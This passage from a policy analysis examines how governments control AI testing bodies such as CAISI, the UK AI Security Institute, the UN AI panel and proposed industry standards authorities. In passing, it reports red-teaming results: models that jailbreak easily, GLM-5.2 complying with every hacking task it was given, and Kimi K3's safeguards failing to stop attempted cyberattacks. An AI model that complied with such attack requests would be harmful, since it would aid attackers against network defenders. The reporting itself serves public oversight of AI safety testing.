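CAISI nevertheless released two more assessments in July. It completed a report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

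| Released | Model | One of the findings | Results on propaganda or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Far easier to jailbreak than American models | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind leading American models at hacking and software tasks | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release | No |
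| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Its safeguards did not stop it attempting cyberattacks | No |

All five assessments were of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. In late 2024, under its old name, the center had published the results of tests it ran jointly with Britain on two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it between completion and release. Updating the market value is harmless, but outsiders cannot tell whether anything else changed.

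On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China's Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He asked why the government had blocked CAISI's reports and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and requested answers by 1 September. The president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish such tests "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion. The block on reports cannot explain why the propaganda results disappeared, because the DeepSeek report of 1 May already lacked them. CAISI may have dropped them to save staff time, or someone may have told it to.

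In November, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News said the center had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center. Later that month, the center's page on the NIST website still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news, though the page is an incomplete record because it also omitted the later Kimi K3 assessment. Officials had tied the pause to carrying out one executive order, but no end to it had been announced.

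### Testing the security reason

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help criminals use the model for cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies may also refuse to share what they know about weapons or foreign hackers with an office that publishes everything.

But the July reports contain much of the information that would stay secret under this argument. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7 percent and GLM-5.2 21.4 percent. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten such tasks. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Z.ai cannot take it back, so this finding could help an attacker more than the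 same finding about a closed American model, whose developer can add safeguards.

The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot's target date for making the model downloadable. The testers reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when told to and given initial access. Publishing these findings warned the people who defend such networks, who would also benefit from the same warning about American models.

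Testers can also publish their results while keeping their methods private. CAISI wrote 30 malicious hacking requests to test GLM-5.2, kept the requests private and published how often the model complied. If a flaw hasn't been fixed yet, delaying publication is usually enough. Software security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a problem before they publish it.

The strongest reason for treating American models differently may be that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements to test them before release. It could download GLM-5.2, but an American developer embarrassed by a report might not renew its agreement. Legislators could address this by requiring developers to give testers access, whereas withholding every report would only reassure the developers.

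According to the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, the administration is not publishing its framework for reviewing the security risks of leading models, but the companies taking part will know the details. If the institute, a critic of the industry, is right, the companies under review can see the rules while independent researchers and customers cannot. The risk of foreign spying might justify keeping some of the rules from the public, but not all of them.

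### The red-teaming study that NIST did not release

The finished report on a NIST exercise went unpublished. In October 2024, AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacking several AI systems, including Meta's language model Llama and a tool from Synthesia that generates video avatars. NIST ran the exercise under its ARIA programme with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), which summarises a Wired investigation, reports that the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as revealing private data.

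The teams also tried out NIST's own guidance on the risks of generative AI and found some of its risk categories too unclear to use. That finding would have been useful to companies following the guidance and to the officials who must now revise NIST's risk framework.

NIST finished the report near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the aim was to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report never came out, and stressed that this was in January 2025. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, and quotes a former NIST employee as saying that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too.

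If these accounts are right, nobody in the new administration had to suppress the study, because NIST had guessed what the administration would want. Hanretty and Koop's definition covers this kind of dependence, but turnover figures and statutes do not show it. However, the accounts come from anonymous sources, and the new administration did not suppress the whole programme. In November, NIST (2025) published a report on a pilot evaluation under ARIA that combined model testing, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users.

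The public knows about the study because outside participants talked to a journalist. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper whose authors include staff of Humane Intelligence, later discussed the exercise as well. Government scientists working alone would have found it harder to talk to the press or discuss the exercise publicly. This supports the argument that mixed membership makes interference more visible, although companies that wanted to use the findings still had to wait a year for an account of them.

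### The UN panel's first report

The UN's scientific panel on AI has more freedom to publish than CAISI because governments have no right to approve its reports. This resulted from a dispute over how much influence governments should have. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that his bloc wanted governments to be able to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel's work, so they adopted a vague resolution.

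The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July to inform a UN meeting of governments on AI. Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence. They said they had found no evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

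They complain that the report names the donors but not how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions. It also omits the panel members' declarations of interest. Members had to disclose conflicts before their appointment, but only the UN has seen those disclosures, so readers cannot judge them. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

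They also object that the panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet its report presents a broad consensus and adds only that "no member endorses every point". Readers cannot tell whether one member doubted a minor forecast or 15 rejected a main conclusion. The report also does not explain why it gives advanced models and catastrophic risks more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. This emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. It may be the right emphasis, but no one can judge that unless the panel explains its reasoning.

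In the panel's defence, it had about four months to produce a report by 40 people from different fields, and a "preliminary" report can leave some procedures for later. Oweke points out that the panel reports annually to keep up with the technology, which leaves less time for review than older scientific bodies have. These points excuse the thin treatment of disagreement more than they excuse the missing donor information, which would have fit on a page.

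The panel also depends on the UN for its staff. According to Tucker and colleagues, its secretariat sits within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote. Oweke writes that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job. A secretariat can influence a report without censoring it, because its staff may choose which papers busy experts see and write the first draft of a summary. Tucker and colleagues want a firm separation between the secretariat and the panel's scientific work.

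### The climate panel's two texts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control over part of what it publishes. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Scientists assess the evidence and write the underlying chapters, which governments do not edit line by line. In the approval sessions, the authors can resist wording that contradicts the chapters.

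In 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group from one summary. Some countries feared that the grouping would be used against them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the longer report, so anyone could see what the governments had removed.

Tucker and colleagues consider this approval process the IPCC's worst independence problem. Oweke sees more value in government involvement, because states are more likely to act on an assessment they took part in. The IPCC's process suits climate treaties, which need the agreement of nearly 200 governments. A government that has approved every line of a summary will find it hard to dispute the science later. But governments don't need to agree that a model scored 57 percent on a hacking test, so AI testing has little to gain from the process.

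It would also be too slow. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate policy has become more politicised. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report 31 days after the model's release, and Kimi K3 had overtaken it by the following week.

The IPCC's use of separate texts for its summary and full report is a useful model. A minister could write a summary of a testing office's report, or a rebuttal, as long as the office's full text came out unedited on the same day. The IPCC also uses fixed terms for uncertainty, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent. A similar scale would let the UN panel show how confident it is in each finding, though a single rating can still hide disagreement among members.

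### Safeguards on publication

A legal duty to publish is an obvious safeguard, but it can fail, as it did at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. US law requires the office to put its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 it moved all of them behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together the military's weaknesses. This may justify editing new reports, but some of the old ones had been public for years, and any interested government could have copied them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the department to explain by 26 August. The office had also lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget, which left fewer people to write reports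 or defend them.

The Pentagon office is part of the department whose weapons it criticises, and that department controls the website. A right to publish is stronger when the body itself holds it and runs its own site. A minister who objected to a report would then have to persuade a court to block it, instead of campaigners having to persuade a court to release it. The law should also let someone outside government sue, such as a member of the legislature, because a failure to publish may not injure anyone in particular and so may leave nobody able to bring a case.

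To limit delay, a law could require a testing office to send each report to the minister and the developer and to publish it 90 days later. Before then, the minister could ask an independent judge to remove particular passages for security reasons. An official who wanted secrecy would have to make the case for it, and if no one did, the report would be published. Some reports would need to be held longer because not every flaw can be fixed in 90 days, but the minister would have to ask for the extension.

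Publishing a list of completed tests would make withholding reports less useful. Suppose developers release 80 models, half of them dangerous in ways that tests would reveal, and an office tests 40 at random, finding 20 dangerous and 20 safe. Officials publish all 20 reports on safe models but only ten on dangerous ones. Readers then see dangerous results in a third of the reports, although half the models are dangerous. They learn little from the absence of a report on the other 50 models, because 40 of those were never tested. Of the 50, 60 percent are dangerous, only slightly more than the 50 percent among all models. A list would show readers which ten of them had been tested.

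If the office publishes a list of the models it has tested, readers can see which ones have no published report. They can conclude that those models did badly, so officials gain little by withholding the reports. Some reports would be missing for innocent reasons, such as a test that went wrong, so the list should give a short reason for each one. Publishing the list takes almost no work, and model names and dates reveal no method of attack, although the names of unreleased models might have to wait until release.

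The right to publish minority opinions protects committee members from their own majority as well as from the government. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and the committee still reaches decisions. In the nine-seat AI council, a six-vote rule would let the government and a single ally block a critical report, but the criticism could still be published if any two members had the right to issue a signed statement. Developers' representatives could use the same right to cast doubt on a sound finding, so each statement should cite its evidence. The right does little for staff at a testing office, who work for one employer and seldom vote. They need protection from dismissal when they object in writing to a change in their results.

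A duty on government to respond comes last because it helps only after a report is published. Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to respond in parliament to the Climate Change Committee's annual progress report by 15 October. The government can reject the advice, but it must do so publicly. Khanna's letter also set a deadline, but no law required Lutnick to meet it. A minister may meet the duty with a few pages of little substance, and journalists may eventually stop reading them. Still, a forum such as the EU's would gain more from a guaranteed response than from another dozen seats.

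## Who can change, bypass or abolish the body

A right to publish or a protected budget lasts only as long as the document that grants it. Changing some founding documents takes the consent of more than a hundred governments, while changing others takes one minister's signature. A government that can't easily change the document can instead have the body's decisions made elsewhere.

### What it takes to undo each legal basis

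A body set up by a minister's or department's decision is the easiest to undo, because nobody outside the government has to agree. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He added that its work did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Kyle presented this as what the team had always done, but he could have changed its job with the same kind of statement.

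An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds more of the government than a department's decision does, but the next president can revoke it immediately. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up by its own decision.

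Only a legislature can repeal a statute. In the United States, this takes the approval of both chambers of Congress, usually including 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An executive order cannot overrule a statute. In September 2025, Trump could approve "Department of War" only as a secondary title for the Defense Department, because Congress had fixed the department's name by law. No statute fixes CAISI's name, so the administration was able to change it twice.

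The members or directors of a company or association can amend its private charter, or founding rules. A government's power over such a body comes mainly from the role the law gives the body. EU law names CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the bodies that write European standards. If legislators removed CEN and CENELEC from that list, their joint AI committee, JTC 21, could keep meeting, but companies would have much less reason to follow its standards.

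The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel by resolution and can change or close it with another resolution. A majority of the states voting is normally enough, and no parliament has to ratify the result.

A treaty is much harder to change. Amending the ILO's constitution requires a two-thirds vote at its Conference and then ratification by two thirds of the member states, including five of the ten that the ILO ranks as most important industrially. An amendment that the Conference adopted in 1986 still lacked enough ratifications almost 40 years later. The rule protects the ILO from hostile governments, but it also blocks reforms that most members want.

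| Legal basis | Example | Who can change or end the body | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's decision | CAISI | The Commerce Secretary | An announcement |
| Executive order | Cyber Safety Review Board | The president | A new order |
| Statute | National AI Advisory Committee | Congress | A new law |
| Private charter | JTC 21 | CEN and CENELEC | A decision under their own rules |
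| UN resolution | UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | A new resolution |
| Treaty | ILO | Its member states | A two-thirds vote and about 125 ratifications |

The strength of a body's legal basis does not reliably predict whether it survives. CAISI has the weakest legal basis in the table but kept much the same duties after a change of president. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which Congress established by statute, closed after Congress cancelled its funding.

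### Two American committees

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyberattacks. Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members came from federal agencies, companies and non-profits. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a break-in that let Chinese hackers read American officials' email.

Within a day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees, saying he wanted to stop the misuse of resources. This included the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone companies. A department memo was enough to dismiss them, so Trump did not have to revoke the Biden order behind the board.

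The Biden administration had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law, but Congress had not done so. Even a statute would probably not have protected its members from removal. Congress had made the Aviation Security Advisory Committee permanent by law in 2014, and the same memo removed that committee's members, so it still existed but had no one serving on it.

The National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, also exists by statute, under a defence law that took effect in January 2021. The Commerce Secretary appoints its members, who must include people from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. By February 2026 it had not met in public since Trump took office more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The senators who sponsored the bill covered in that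 article said it built on the committee's recommendations.

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the committee may meet only when a designated federal official calls the meeting or approves it in advance. The statute that created the committee requires a report at least every three years but sets no minimum number of meetings. American courts generally order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific step, so anyone who sued over the lack of meetings would have a weak case.

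The two committees were in different departments, so comparing them does not cleanly isolate the effect of a statute. The clearest difference is how easily each could return. Under the law that Biden's order relied on, the cyber board lapses after two years unless the Homeland Security Secretary extends it. The AI committee remains in statute, so any future Commerce Secretary could appoint members and call a meeting without asking Congress.

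A better statute would set a minimum number of meetings and let some of the members call one. In a nine-seat AI council divided equally among three groups, a rule that any three members can call a meeting would let the civil society members do so without the other groups. Members would also have to stay in office until their successors take over, because neither rule helps if the seats are empty.

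### Moving the decisions elsewhere

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They had to consult NIST, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

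The NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models are supposed to give the government access up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA must consult several offices before it decides. Lennett names the cyber director and the science adviser among them, but not NIST, CAISI's parent. CAISI has no formal part in the decision, though it may still have some influence through its staff, who reportedly answer informally to the White House.

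The order also set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. NDTV noted that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. In June, the government had blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks over national security concerns. Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the block.

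None of this changed CAISI's legal status, its budget or the membership of the NIST AI Consortium. Suppose a nine-seat council reviews 50 models a year, five of which could carry out serious cyberattacks. If an order sends those five to an intelligence agency, the council keeps its equal seats and 90 percent of its work but no longer reviews the models that matter most.

The government had good reasons to involve the security agencies. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and can handle secrets that a consortium of about 280 organizations cannot. The government also had only 30 days to set up the clearinghouse. But the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it has an interest in keeping some software flaws secret. A testing center without that interest would be a useful check on the NSA's judgment.

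The change also affected which outsiders had influence. In late May the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for an earlier draft, which set an early access period of up to 90 days. It cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly lobbied against the order. The consortium's university and civil society members had no comparable way to reach the president.

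A law can make a body harder to bypass by giving its work a legal effect that officials cannot get elsewhere, as with the vaccine committee's votes on what insurers must cover. The EU's AI Act provides weaker protection, requiring only that the Commission consult the Advisory Forum before writing its own specifications. For CAISI, Congress could require the NSA to obtain the center's written assessment before classifying a model, except in emergencies. The NSA could still disagree with the assessment.

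### The bills on CAISI

Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that at a January 2026 hearing, Representative Obernolte argued it was unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should put the center into law, but wanted it to focus on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. An administration can therefore support a permanent CAISI while wanting other agencies to make the security decisions.

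On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made CAISI permanent and authorised $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The center would have written voluntary guidelines, evaluated AI systems and monitored progress in AI.

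The draft was then split into 11 bills so that different committees could handle the parts. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the CAISI bill on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, a total of $120 million, compared with $300 million over three years in the draft. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte proposed restoring the $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million a year but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

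Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. The cap shows a drawback of putting a body into law, because changing a limit that a department could otherwise change quickly would take an act of Congress. The bill would also give the center its fourth name since 2023, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and an executive order could no longer change the name.

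None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on the safety of advanced models. The CAISI bill is more likely to survive the change in control because both parties voted for it.

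The Senate's own proposal, the Future of AI Innovation Act from two Democrats and two Republicans, would authorise CAISI to develop guidance and performance benchmarks. The silence of the National AI Advisory Committee suggests that authorisation alone would not stop a hostile administration from letting the work lapse. To protect the center's testing, Congress would have to require a minimum amount of it.

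### The UK institute

The UK government promised in January 2025 to put its institute on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, not to give it power over them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that the science ministry wanted to make the institute an arm's-length body, which the government would fund but not run from day to day. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that by September 2026 no bill had appeared under Keir Starmer or his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham.

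Instead, Burnham broke up the science ministry on 22 July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). He could move it without an act of parliament because it had been a directorate of the ministry. The ministry had published its plan for the institute's spending up to 2029/30 nine months earlier.

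Moves like this do harm even when nobody intends it. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Such departures would be a serious loss for a testing body that already struggles to compete with AI companies for staff.

The institute has gained influence from being closer to the prime minister. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that, in the institute's view, AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he also asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. His decision benefited the public, but a prime minister who found such a letter inconvenient could keep it private.

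The move also complicates scrutiny by parliament. The House of Commons committee that has looked most closely at AI safety this autumn, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, oversees the business department, not the Cabinet Office. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

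The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of parliament and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a model's release.

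This division helps the institute because developers can show their models more freely to testers who cannot punish them, and the testers don't have to defend a ban in court. But the proposed law would protect the regulator more than the institute. If the government weakened the institute, the regulator would have to find its evidence elsewhere, perhaps from the companies it regulates.

In September, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had proposed a single independent oversight body, established by statute, that would set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Ministers would have less control over the rules than under the business committee's plan, but one body would hold more power.

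### What each plan would leave with government

The table shows which of the five means of control the government would keep. Each plan leaves some details open, so the table assumes the usual terms for each kind of body.

| Plan | Appointments | Money | Agenda | Publication | Changing or closing the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill on CAISI | Kept | Shared with Congress, as now | Mostly kept; the law lists tasks and officials choose the tests | Kept | Lost; Congress must act |
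| UK institute as a statutory arm's-length body | Mostly kept; ministers choose the board | Kept, through a grant | Shared with the board | Depends on the statute | Lost; Parliament must act |
| *Guardrails for growth*: the institute | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| *Guardrails for growth*: the new regulator | Mostly kept | Depends on the bill | Shared; ministers set the limits on risk | Partly lost; the committee wants the limits and evidence made public | Lost; Parliament must act |

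The House bill would therefore remove only the power to close CAISI, which the Commerce Department has not needed in order to influence the center. The administration has replaced the center's heads, stopped its reports and given major decisions to other agencies, and it could still do all of this under a law that only made the center permanent. The bill would still be worth passing, because a future administration could then rebuild CAISI without starting from nothing.

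Even a statutory body can shrink before legislators vote on its future. In March 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced the abolition of NHS England, the body that runs the English health service. Its managers began planning to cut its headquarters staff by about half while the act that established it was still in force.

UK ministers have not accepted the case for a law. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the business committee in September that he was considering all options. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it compelled AI companies by law. The risk is real because most of these companies are American or Chinese, and the institute has few other ways to see an unreleased model.

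His objection applies to new duties for developers, but not to most of the protections the institute lacks. Parliament could give the institute's head a fixed term, require the government to publish any instructions to the institute and forbid ministers to close it by announcement, without imposing any duties on AI companies. A right to publish could lead some developers to stop cooperating with the institute, so Parliament could limit it at first to models already on sale, which the institute can test without a developer's permission.

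## Industry-run bodies and the case for government control

Fixed terms, published instructions and protection from closure limit ministers' power over a testing body inside government. Another option is to move the body out of government, so that no minister appoints its head, pays its staff or can close it by announcement. American AI companies spent much of 2026 planning such a body, and most of their plans borrow from FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for brokers.

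### How FINRA works

FINRA makes and enforces rules, monitors brokerage firms and runs brokers' qualifying exams, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet*. Its member firms pay fees based on their revenue, trading and number of brokers. They can't avoid the fees by joining a rival, because FINRA is the only registered association, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains.

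Member firms elect seven of FINRA's governors, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms. The board appoints the rest, so the public has no part in choosing the governors who represent it.

The government has much more control over FINRA's rules than over its people or money. To change a rule, FINRA usually files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself and remove a governor for cause. But it does not choose FINRA's governors or approve its budget, though it does both for the PCAOB, the audit board.

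When FINRA's staff accuse a firm of misconduct, a FINRA panel hears the case. A firm that loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. This can take a long time. According to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), FINRA took four years to investigate Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, and impose more than $70,000 in sanctions, and his appeals took another six. The Alliance, which litigates against federal agencies, supports Black in court, so this is one side's account.

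### Private bodies with public power

The Alliance argues that FINRA must be either a government body or a private one. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use public power only if a government agency supervises it. If FINRA is part of government, the Constitution determines who may appoint its leaders, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss them at will.

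FINRA has survived most of the challenges so far. It accused the broker Alpine Securities of misappropriating more than $54.5 million, and Alpine challenged the constitutionality of the enforcement proceedings, according to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement Proceedings*. In November 2024 an appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. In 2026 a district judge dismissed the rest of the case, ruling for FINRA on seven claims and finding she had no jurisdiction over the eighth, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

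The underlying questions remain open. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that the Trump administration opposed Alpine's petition only because the case had come too early, and did not defend FINRA's structure. In another 2026 case, an appeals court upheld FINRA's power over a firm owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about punishing people without a jury trial, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). In October, a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

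*Between Contract and Command* (2026), a law review article, argues that FINRA's critics overlook the contracts through which firms accept its authority. This only partly answers the critics, because a broker who declines the contract cannot trade with the public.

A private AI body that could block a model would face the same difficulty, because courts would probably require a federal agency to review its decisions, and almost every federal agency now answers to the president. A private charter therefore protects a body's independence best when its decisions are not binding.

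### Hassabis's proposal and the order that stalled

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He wants it to follow the example of FINRA and have federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract leading researchers and run tests on large computers.

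The body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

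Demis Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he envisaged a board with an independent majority, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. His essay mentions independent experts and open-source representatives, but not a majority. Neither account mentions seats for consumer or civil rights groups. The essay also leaves open which agency would oversee the body, who would appoint the board and whether the body would publish its results.

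Other AI leaders welcomed the idea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that all three wanted outside tests before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models.

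The companies had a practical reason to want formal oversight, since a predictable regulator would cost them less than surprise orders. When the government blocked Anthropic's best models in June, there was no established procedure for releasing them. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that Trump administration officials had circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the leading developers. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of later reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

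### An authority without government, and an accord with it

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

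The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require of them. 李 adds that the planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Their candidates for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser. They had not formally approached everyone on the list.

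The authority's enforcement powers were also undecided, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). By early December, there was no public sign of a launch or a chief executive.

Meta opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The proposed body would not assess Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, but could do so later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body would become a barrier to competitors, since its three founders would help decide which models need testing and what counts as passing.

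Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The promises are voluntary, and President Trump called the approach "self-policing".

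On 3 December officials met the six companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees also aim to hold their first reviews by 31 January.

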